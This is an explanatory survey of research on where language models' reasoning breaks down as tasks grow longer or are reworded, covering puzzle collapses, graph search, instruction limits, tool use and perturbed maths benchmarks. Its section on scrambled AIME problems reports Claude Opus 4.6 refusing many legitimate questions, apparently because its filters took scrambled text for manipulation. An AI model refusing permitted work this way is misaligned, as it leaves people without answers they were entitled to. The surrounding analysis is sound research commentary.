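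Evidence that teaching easy problems first helps is mixed. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained models on rules that produce each number in a sequence from earlier ones. Models that learned all the rules together could generalize to at most four rules, and adding the rules one at a time raised that limit. But *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from training language models on deductive reasoning problems in easy-to-hard order.

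### Models that extend their own data

Saparov's third model could go two steps beyond its training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, based a training method on this kind of small margin. They first trained a small transformer on problems with correct answers, such as additions of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 problems one digit longer, and its own answers, rather than supplied correct ones, became training data for the next round.

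| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter on the model's own answers | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with digits reversed | 16 digits | None | 100 digits, near-perfect |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Drop unusually short answers | 70 digits, above 98% |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Drop short answers; keep those on which four of five models agree | 10 × 10 digits |
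| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | Keep answers on which all three models agree | 30 moves |

The two addition tasks show how much the encoding matters. When both numbers and the answer are written last digit first, the order in which people work out sums on paper, the model needs only a small, fixed part of the input for each digit it writes. In the normal order, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry from the last digits. Reversed addition needed no filter, but without one, ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds.

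Lee and colleagues call this collapse an error avalanche. Wrong answers in the training data lead the next model to make more mistakes, which then enter the training data for the model after it. A simple defence is to keep only the answers on which separately trained models agree, because their mistakes often differ. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but the answers on which at least four of the five agreed were 93.3% correct.

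The method works only if accuracy declines gradually just past the edge of the training data. If accuracy dropped to zero at the first unfamiliar size, the model would have no correct answers to learn from. This happens with multiplication when the model has to give the product without written steps, and self-improvement fails there. The method also requires somebody to put problems in order of difficulty, which is easy to do by number of digits but much harder for most real work.

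### Whether the edge moved or disappeared

Self-improvement extended both the model's competence and its training data. By the time the model could add 100-digit numbers, it had trained on its own answers to problems with numbers almost that long. Later models could handle more digits beyond their training data than earlier ones could, but each model still had a limit.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, came closer to removing this limit. They trained a small non-transformer network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned from records of a hand-built program doing schoolbook arithmetic. The records showed every symbol the program read and wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state. After training on 250 records of decimal additions with at most three digits, the network could add 5,000-digit numbers,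 the longest the researchers tried. For decimal multiplication, 10,000 records with at most five digits were enough to reach 1,000 digits.

The researchers then extracted a finite set of rules from the trained networks and proved that these rules carry out the arithmetic correctly at any length. Their proof for the networks themselves depends on assumptions that they checked by experiment.

A proof is useful because tests on random problems can miss failures. Papazov and colleagues cite the Neural GPU, an earlier network that solved random binary arithmetic problems 100 times longer than its training examples. In later tests, it failed on sums with long runs of carries, which are rare in random numbers. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested numbers made of a single repeated digit.

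Their network can add numbers much longer than those in its training data because a longer sum requires no new kind of step. It reads one symbol at a time, and the combinations of digits and carries in a 5,000-digit sum also occur in short ones. The training data was limited in length but covered the individual steps, so the network's competence still matches its data if both are measured in steps. This training requires a complete record of the steps taken by a program that can already solve the task.

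Another approach keeps the model within the lengths it saw in training, without raising that limit. In Sudoku experiments, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had a model summarize its reasoning as it went. Each stretch of reasoning stayed about as long as those in training, while the total length varied by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as much easier than handling longer inputs directly, since transformers still rarely work reliably on inputs many times longer than those in training.

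### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments use tiny models that learn one task from scratch. Lee's main model had 14 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Bhatia's was trained only on puzzle solutions. A commercial model is trained on text about many subjects and may be able to use related knowledge when a task is unfamiliar. Its developers can also add training data where they find gaps. The experiments therefore show that gaps in data can cause abrupt failures, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

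The evidence on model size is mixed. When Lee and colleagues repeated reversed addition with pretrained language models, the one with three billion parameters went further beyond its training data than the one with one billion. Saparov and colleagues found no such benefit in graph search. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that adding parameters or examples often does not determine whether a model can handle longer inputs.

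Distance from the training data is also much harder to define for a large model. A 17-digit sum is one digit beyond a training set that stops at 16, but there is no comparable measure for a legal question or a programming task. Commercial reasoning models fail abruptly on sufficiently complex graph problems, but outsiders without access to the training data cannot tell whether those problems fall outside it or the models have reached some other limit.

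## Raising difficulty one step at a time

Researchers who can't see a commercial model's training data can still control the difficulty of the test. They write a program that generates one kind of problem, with a single setting for difficulty, such as the number of pieces in a puzzle. A second program checks the answers. The researchers then raise the setting step by step and plot the model's success rate, which shows where the model begins to fail and how sharply its success rate falls as the setting rises. Most benchmarks can't show this because their problems differ in many ways at once. Newly generated problems are also unlikely to appear word for word in the training data. However, the curve alone doesn't explain the failures, and a higher setting doesn't always make a problem harder for a model.

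### Four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player makes red and blue checkers on opposite sides of a row swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

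The models had to list every move, and a simulator carried out the moves in order. A single illegal move counted as failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The main comparison was between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3.

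On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, so reasoning delayed the collapse, but both kinds scored zero on the largest.

Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, even though most were far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then continued with wrong ones. It found the right solution late on medium puzzles and never found it on the hardest.

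Shojaee and colleagues then put a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar to the models.

### Disks and moves

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. The number of disks is a misleading scale for judging how abrupt this drop is, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, which is 2ᵈ − 1 moves for d disks.

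The pⁿ model, in which every move has the same chance of being right, provides a check. An 18.2% success rate over 255 moves implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The other rows of the table apply that accuracy to puzzles of other sizes.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% (predicted) |
| 6 | 63 | 66% (predicted) |
| 7 | 127 | 43% (predicted) |
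| 8 | 255 | 18% (measured) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% (predicted) |

A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. Rare, unrelated errors are therefore enough to explain R1's collapse between eight and nine disks. The same predictions decline gradually when plotted against the number of moves.

Other results from the experiment don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. If its accuracy per move had stayed the same, the first mistake would have come after about the same number of moves in both puzzles. Its moves apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew, even near the start of the solution.

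The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. It usually went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. That explanation would fit the training experiments, but the puzzle results can't confirm it.

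### The dispute over the collapse

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with writing most of this short comment.

One correct objection was that the experiment had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version. This made little difference to the main result, because most models had already failed with three pairs.

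Lawsen's second objection concerned the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with 12 or perhaps 13 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't be the cause. Lawsen accepted this and argued that the models stop early by choice. In one reply that a user posted online, the model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

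Shojaee and colleagues responded that, with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves. An illegal move is an error, whereas a model that stops after 40 correct moves might be saving space. This is good evidence that many failures were real, but it doesn't rule out that a model cut its reasoning short because the task looked long, and then wrote the moves without working them out. The drop in reasoning near the collapse would also fit that explanation.

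They also tested whether randomness in a model's choice of words caused the collapse. R1 still collapsed when they made it choose the most probable token every time, slightly earlier, at eight disks. The setting mattered far more in Blocks World, where R1 collapsed at four blocks without randomness. With randomness, it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse completely until 30 blocks. So the position of an edge can depend on a setting unrelated to the problem. The test isn't evidence against pⁿ, however, because a model that always picks the most probable token can still pick the wrong one.

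Lawsen's third point was that a long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move. Blocks World has many possible moves at every turn, and finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The prompt required the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder task than the one it was graded on. Shojaee and colleagues agree that the number of moves can't be used to compare difficulty between puzzles, and they draw their main conclusions from changes within each puzzle.

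Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data and that writing one doesn't test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The two results are compatible. The models know the method but fail when they have to carry out hundreds of steps themselves, which would also explain why giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The program is good enough for someone who just wants the puzzle solved.

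### Longer searches through a graph

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* introduced a dataset called DeepRD that addresses several of these objections. Each problem is a list of one-way links between numbered points, and the model has to find a route from one point to another. The length of the answer grows in proportion to the difficulty setting, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi it doubles with each extra disk.

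The difficulty depends on the lookahead, as in the graph-search training experiments, and the number of branches. Suppose the links are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the model has to get from 5 to 6. Two links leave the starting point, so the problem has two branches. Following each branch for one step leads to 4 and 3, which doesn't show which branch is right. A second step leads to 1 and 6, so the first move must be to 3. The lookahead is the number of search steps needed to identify the right first move, which here is 2. A chain with no side branches has a lookahead of 1 at any length, since there is only one possible first move.

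The hard problems in NLGraph, an older benchmark, are hard only because their graphs have many points; the graphs' average lookahead is no more than about 1.8. Graph search looked almost solved on these problems, where o3-mini scored 99% and R1 96%, compared with 75% for the ordinary model GPT-4o.

DeepRD raises the lookahead from 2 to 800, with 2 to 16 branches and ten problems for each combination. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, or lower when there were more branches, and eventually fell to zero. The larger model o3, tested on only a few settings to save money, solved 10% of problems with two branches at lookaheads of 300 and 512 and almost none with more branches.

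Output limits don't explain this. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew, as the models had done near the collapse on the puzzles. A test with simple chains gives stronger evidence. The models failed on long chains when the prompt listed the links in random order, but they were nearly perfect when the links followed the order of the route. So they could write a long answer, but they had trouble finding each next link in a long, shuffled list.

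The researchers also read some of R1's reasoning on problems with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that there was no route, it had overlooked a link that was in the prompt. In five, it had missed a link leaving the starting point. When R1 gave a wrong route, it had usually invented a link, and in 11 of 20 cases it had also overlooked one. After the first mistake, R1 often continued correctly along the wrong branch.

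This resembles the pⁿ model because a single early error ruins the answer. However, step accuracy is unlikely to stay constant. A graph with a lookahead of 100 has at least 200 links if there are two branches and at least 1,600 if there are sixteen, so adding steps or branches gives the model a longer list to search at each step. That would make success fall faster than pⁿ and explain why the drop comes at a shorter lookahead when there are more branches. Ten problems per setting are too few to measure the steepness of the drop with much precision.

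### From routes to proofs

The same team rewrote the graphs as logic problems. Each link became a fact about invented words, such as "if someone is movo, then they are retil", and the model had to name the next step of a proof. This version is harder to hand over to a program because the model must first translate the sentences.

Accuracy collapsed much earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, even though the model had to give only one step. It settled at about 50% with two branches and about 25% with four, which is what random guessing would achieve. A score of 50% on a two-way choice can therefore reflect guessing rather than partial ability.

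The DeepRD study compared these limits with large collections of real data. In a graph of facts from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 was around the 99th percentile, so nearly all pairs of points were within the range that reasoning models could handle. In the NaturalProofs collection of mathematical proofs, however, the median length was 16 lines and a quarter of proofs had more than 32, which means many were as long as the lookaheads at which proof planning collapsed.

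Neither comparison gives a failure rate for real use. Two random points in a graph don't usually correspond to a question anyone would ask, and the number of lines in a proof isn't the same as lookahead. In a more relevant, direct test on real proofs, researchers changed one detail in a proof, such as a number or an inequality sign, and asked the models to find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped sharply on longer proofs. But the models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, and the collection contains mistakes of its own, so the drop may be partly due to bad data.

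### Tasks that decline gradually, and tasks that don't decline

Most of the tests so far used problems in which one mistake ruins a long answer. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range, testing 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem. It left out problems whose solutions would be too long for a model to write.

The shape of the decline varied with the task. In arithmetic and sorting, accuracy fell gradually, roughly in a straight line. In Sudoku, it fell from 80–90% on four-by-four grids to below 10% on nine-by-nine grids, though the puzzle had also grown from 16 cells to 81.

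The Tower of Hanoi gives a clearer case. Most models with openly available weights did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six. The sixth disk raises the number of moves from 31 to 63. Even if a model solved only half of the five-disk puzzles, pⁿ would predict a success rate of about 24% with six disks. A constant error rate per move therefore isn't enough to explain these models' fall to zero, although it was enough to explain R1's results.

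In other tasks, raising the setting did little harm or helped. In cryptarithmetic, where the model has to work out a sum whose digits are replaced by letters, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Its accuracy at colouring graphs so that no two linked points share a colour fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that extra constraints can give a model more ways to narrow down the answer. Their general claim that models show sharp cliffs rather than gradual degradation is therefore broader than their results support.

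Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, each with at least five levels of difficulty. Averaged over all the models and puzzles, success dropped most between levels 3 and 4. The individual puzzles differed considerably:

| Puzzle | Level at which some models began to fail | Models that went furthest |
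|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 1 | Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro, at level 1 only |
| River Crossing | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, stable throughout |
| Checker Jumping | 2 | GPT-5 Pro |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, past level 3 |
| Logic formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3 | GPT-5 Pro, to level 6 |
| Water jugs | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, to level 4 |
| Rubik's Cube | 4 | DeepSeek V3.2, to level 6 |

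The early failures in Sudoku are less surprising given that the prompt used the 81-character format of a full nine-by-nine grid. Accuracy in BeyondBench had also dropped below 10% at that size.

Utsho and colleagues define the point of collapse as the level where success drops fastest. Even a gently declining curve has such a point, so the definition can be used to locate a cliff but not to establish that there is one. The levels are also based on the researchers' estimates of difficulty, so a large drop between levels 3 and 4 of a puzzle may only reflect a large jump in difficulty.

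Utsho and colleagues propose that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, while one that relies on surface patterns would collapse. But a system that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate per step would also seem to collapse on the Tower of Hanoi when difficulty is measured in disks. They give the pⁿ formula themselves when describing the puzzle. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from the shape of a curve unless they first account for the number of steps.

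### Longer texts

Researchers have also reported collapses in performance as the input gets longer. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* tested a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about texts of different lengths and scored how much the words of its answers overlapped with those of the correct ones. The score fell from 0.556 to 0.302 as the texts grew from 40% to 50% of the model's maximum input, or from roughly 51,000 to 64,000 tokens. It was steady for shorter texts and stayed low for longer ones.

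The steady part of the curve is hard to interpret because the short and long texts came from different collections. The short ones were encyclopedia passages of about 1,000 tokens, and the long ones were mostly whole stories. The change of collection can't explain the drop, because all texts above 20% of the maximum came from the same source. But the researchers didn't cut or pad any text, so longer inputs were also different stories with different questions. A fairer test would keep the same question and vary the amount of text around it. The ATLAS tests of 26 models found a mostly gradual decline up to 128,000 tokens, which is another reason not to generalize from this one model.

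Performance can also fall steeply when outputs are long. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, by the independent researcher Hennadii Kutomanov (2026), cites an experiment in which GPT-4o translated programs from one programming language to another. It reports that the model left out substantial parts of 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines, but of 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines. If every line carried the same small risk of omission, the short excerpts would have to average about 18 lines to produce these figures. Unless they were that short, the risk per line rose as the programs grew.

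### More instructions at once

Kutomanov's own experiments in *Instruction Capacity* (2026) vary the number of instructions. In the first, GPT-4o mini had to copy out a text of random words while applying a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. Because the words are random, the rules are independent, so adding a rule makes the task harder only by increasing the number of rules.

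Across 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, that number fell to about 18 or 19, so the limit depends on how often the model has to use the rules. Accuracy declined smoothly, except when the whole answer lost its structure.

The follow-up covered seven models, most of them small and cheap, and separated three kinds of error: losing one's place in the text, making the wrong replacement, and changing a word to which no rule applied. The original score did not distinguish between the first two and ignored the third. Of the answers that changed words without a rule, 66% had every required replacement correct and so had received full marks. By the new measure, the seven models could handle between 10 and 36 rules at a 50% success rate. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier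 37 or 38, which used a 95% standard. A single author wrote both papers.

In a larger test, IFScale, 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's review, the shape of the decline depended on the model. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, while GPT-4o declined exponentially, with the largest losses at the start. The reasoning models gave users the least warning because they made so few mistakes before the drop. With all 500 words, the best models still included 68%.

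The scoring method matters here as well. The same review describes a test of five models in which almost every answer broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules. A model could get this result while still following most of the rules. If it followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow 76 of the 80 on average but produce a perfect answer only 1.7% of the time.

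### How far newer models have moved the edge

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. The difficulty levels at which they failed are now mainly of historical interest. It is more useful to look at how results on the same puzzles changed as models improved.

The 2026 state-space study allows a rough comparison of older and newer models because it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the original models in the puzzle dispute, as well as the later Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. On River Crossing, the two later models remained stable across the whole tested range, while the others often failed from level 2 onwards. On logic formulas, GPT-5 Pro was still perfect at level 6, while most models began to fail at level 3. On water jugs, Gemini 3 Pro got only one level further than the others before it failed too.

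The progress was uneven. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, but it failed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, where DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. The study records that failure as a collapse, its term for an answer that was incomplete or that the checking program couldn't read. Lawsen's objection applies again, since a model that abbreviated its list of moves would fall into the same category as one that had lost track of the disks.

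Utsho and colleagues describe the stronger models as failing gracefully, because those models usually gave a complete but wrong answer where weaker models gave none. But such an answer is harder for a user to spot than a missing one.

Results on logic problems agree with those on the puzzles, over a limited range. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generated problems that needed 3 to 11 layers of deduction and measured how many layers a model's valid reasoning covered. On the deepest problems, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking averaged 10.3 layers, while the smaller QwQ-32B averaged 7.1 and the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B only 2.9. Writing more didn't guarantee greater depth. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 6,000 tokens to reach 4.8 layers, while Opus used about 3,500 to reach 10.3. Because the test stops at 11 layers, it can't show where Opus would begin to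 fail, or whether Opus would get past the lookaheads of 16 to 32 at which older models' proof planning collapsed.

Exact copying remained difficult for some 2026 models. Kutomanov cites a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model tried, copied contract passages without error only 56% of the time. In another test, models copied random strings almost flawlessly but wrote the wrong number of characters when the string was one character repeated many times. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 224 in one case and 79,984 in another. Although a repeated string looks simpler than a random one, it has no distinct parts the model can use to track its position.

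### What changes when models can use tools

A model that can write and run a program doesn't need to carry out every step itself. In the Tower of Hanoi, a correct program works for 5 disks and for 15, so success depends on whether the program is right, and the number of disks hardly matters until the computer runs out of time or space. For this puzzle, using a program removes both the cliff and the gradual decline, rather than just moving them to larger numbers of disks.

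On a broader set of tasks, the gains from tools were large but incomplete. On the hardest group of problems in BeyondBench, GPT-5 scored 50.3% without tools, 67.2% when it could run code and 71.7% with all the tools available. The smallest version, GPT-5-nano, rose from 22.3% to 69.8%, nearly matching the full model. Web search added very little, as expected, because the problems were newly generated. These scores are averages over many tasks and problem sizes, so they don't show whether the remaining failures came suddenly or gradually.

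Models can also be bad at using tools. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5 handled its tools successfully 94.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a model with three billion parameters. A program helps only after the model has turned the problem into something a program can solve. That is easy with numbered links or disks on pegs. With a proof written in ordinary language, the model has to extract the facts and their connections correctly, or the program will give a wrong answer even if it runs perfectly.

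## Small changes to familiar questions

Some tests keep a problem's difficulty about the same but change a detail that should not matter, such as a name, a number or the wording. Anyone who can work out the change from a £50 note can do it for any customer and any purchase under £50. If a model answers the original question correctly but gets the altered one wrong, it may have learned that particular question rather than the general method.

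That inference holds only if the altered question is the same problem for anyone with the skill, and most disputes about these tests are over whether it is.

### One question, changed six ways

Take the question "Maya buys 6 notebooks at £4 each and pays with a £50 note. How much change does she get?" Multiplying and then subtracting gives £26.

| Change | New text | Correct answer | Does the old method work? |
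|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Tomas buys the notebooks | £26 | Yes |
| Similar numbers | 7 notebooks at £3 each | £29 | Yes |
| Larger numbers | 37 notebooks at £48 each, paid for with £2,000 | £224 | Yes, with harder arithmetic |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The shop also sells pens at £2 each." | £26 | Yes |
| Ambiguous sentence | "One of the notebooks turns out to be damaged." | £26, or £30 if she returns it | It depends on the reading |
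| New rule | "The first notebook costs £4, and each one after that costs £1 more than the last." | £11 | No |

A wrong answer after the name change is good evidence of brittleness, because the problem is exactly the same. Changing the numbers keeps the method the same but can make the arithmetic harder. The new numbers also have to make sense, since Maya can't buy £60 of notebooks with a £50 note. Advanced problems need stricter conditions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) allows new side lengths in one olympiad triangle problem only if one side is more than twice as long as another.

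The sentence about the damaged notebook makes the question unclear, so a model that answers £30 hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The new rule changes only a few words of the question, but the old method now gives the wrong answer. A model that still answers £26 may be repeating a familiar solution, while one that gives some other wrong answer may find the new problem harder.

### Templates and memorized answers

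The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. For some models, including GPT-4o, the overall drop was negligible.

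Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. They also mentioned a simpler possibility, that some of the original questions had ended up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems like these and has also memorized the answers to half of the originals. It scores 90% on the originals, because it gets the memorized half right and 80% of the rest, but only 80% on new versions. The model's skill is the same on both sets, and the lower score is the better estimate of it. A drop from the originals to the variants therefore can't show by itself that a skill is fragile.

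The scores also varied between sets of new versions. Each set had one version of every question, and the gap between the best and worst scores on the 50 sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragility, but chance alone can produce gaps of that size. If a model had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically be about 16 points apart. The essay *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper as a case study of shortcomings in statistical analysis.

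*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later retested 20 of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found much weaker evidence of a drop. After accounting for some questions being harder than others, it found a statistically significant difference between originals and variants for only eight models. The other 12 may also have been affected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect small drops reliably.

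Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. When they allowed for this, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models. The remaining drops seemed to have several causes. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop when it wrote a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, no longer showed a significant drop when the prompt had it list the given quantities first. Długosz and colleagues concluded that reliance on learned patterns was the only explanation left for just two models. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

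### Sentences that should make no difference

The largest accuracy drops in *GSM-Symbolic*, of up to 65%, came from adding a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the added sentences for the new test. Accuracy again fell sharply. But when another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each added sentence was truly irrelevant, only 117 of the 945 passed. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

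One rejected sentence said that reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as worth two points instead of three, and a careful reader would probably change the total. A sentence that passed said that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later month. Most of the original drop may therefore have come from models reasonably using information that the testers had meant them to ignore.

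The check may also have removed some sentences that were irrelevant but tempting, which this test needs most. A second, more lenient check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the sentences, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the objection, but nobody outside the original team can apply the same check to the 2024 questions.

### Harder problems and scrambled text

MATH-Perturb (2025) made both simple and hard changes to competition maths problems. In the notebook example, a simple change would be a new price, and a hard change would be a rule that each notebook costs more than the last. A model that fails only after hard changes may be applying a familiar method where it no longer works, or the new problem may be too difficult for it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) raise this ambiguity as an objection to tests that make the mathematics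 more complex.

Their own benchmark applies 13 reversible changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, and leaves the mathematics unchanged. Some changes are mild, such as putting "not not" before a number or adjective. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text back and forth across a grid. Except for the "not not" change, the prompt includes an explanation of how the text was altered and an instruction to restore it, which a person could do with pen and paper, before solving the problem.

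The most capable proprietary models mostly coped well. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer, which is at least a failure that users can see. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The five open-weight models had average drops of up to 54%. They handled changes to the vocabulary fairly well and did worst when the scrambling broke up words, which also breaks up the tokens that models normally work with. The direction of the text also affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% respectively.

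These drops don't necessarily show that a model's mathematical skill is brittle, because the model has to restore the text before it can use that skill. Suppose a problem has 300 characters and one misread character ruins it. A model that reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time would recover 74% of such problems, and one with 99% accuracy would recover only 5%. Real models can often guess a damaged word from its context, so the true effect is probably smaller. The benchmark also counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong. On one of the grid tasks, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got every problem wrong.

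Golikov and colleagues also tested models without changing the text of any question. They put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. All five open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the proprietary models were less affected. A model may therefore solve a familiar question when it is asked alone but fail it after working through others.

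### Typos, padding and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made ordinary changes to widely used tests. They added typos and extra spaces, placed quotation marks or blank lines around the question, added emotional phrases or a role for the model to play, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the sampled questions still contained all the crucial information.

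For each kind of change, the table gives the loss from the most harmful variant, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added phrases or roles | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
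| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The benchmark's headline figure, a loss of about 21%, matches the six-test average for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, under the most harmful kind of padding. Averaged over the four columns, the loss was 2.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1% for GPT-5. These figures also use only the worst variant of each kind of change, so losses from a typical change would be smaller.

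Small losses can still matter when people compare models. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each test before and after a single change, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places, so a changed order may reflect only a small shift in scores. Adding quotation marks or blank lines disturbed the order most, while splitting words hardly affected it. A lead of one or two points on a single version of a test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

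Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results came from the wording. This share is 0% if the model solves the same questions however they are worded, and 100% if it is equally likely to solve every version of every question. Wording accounted for about half of the variation for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two proprietary models. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so random changes between runs also count as effects of wording. Inconsistency also caused most of the best models' errors on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*.

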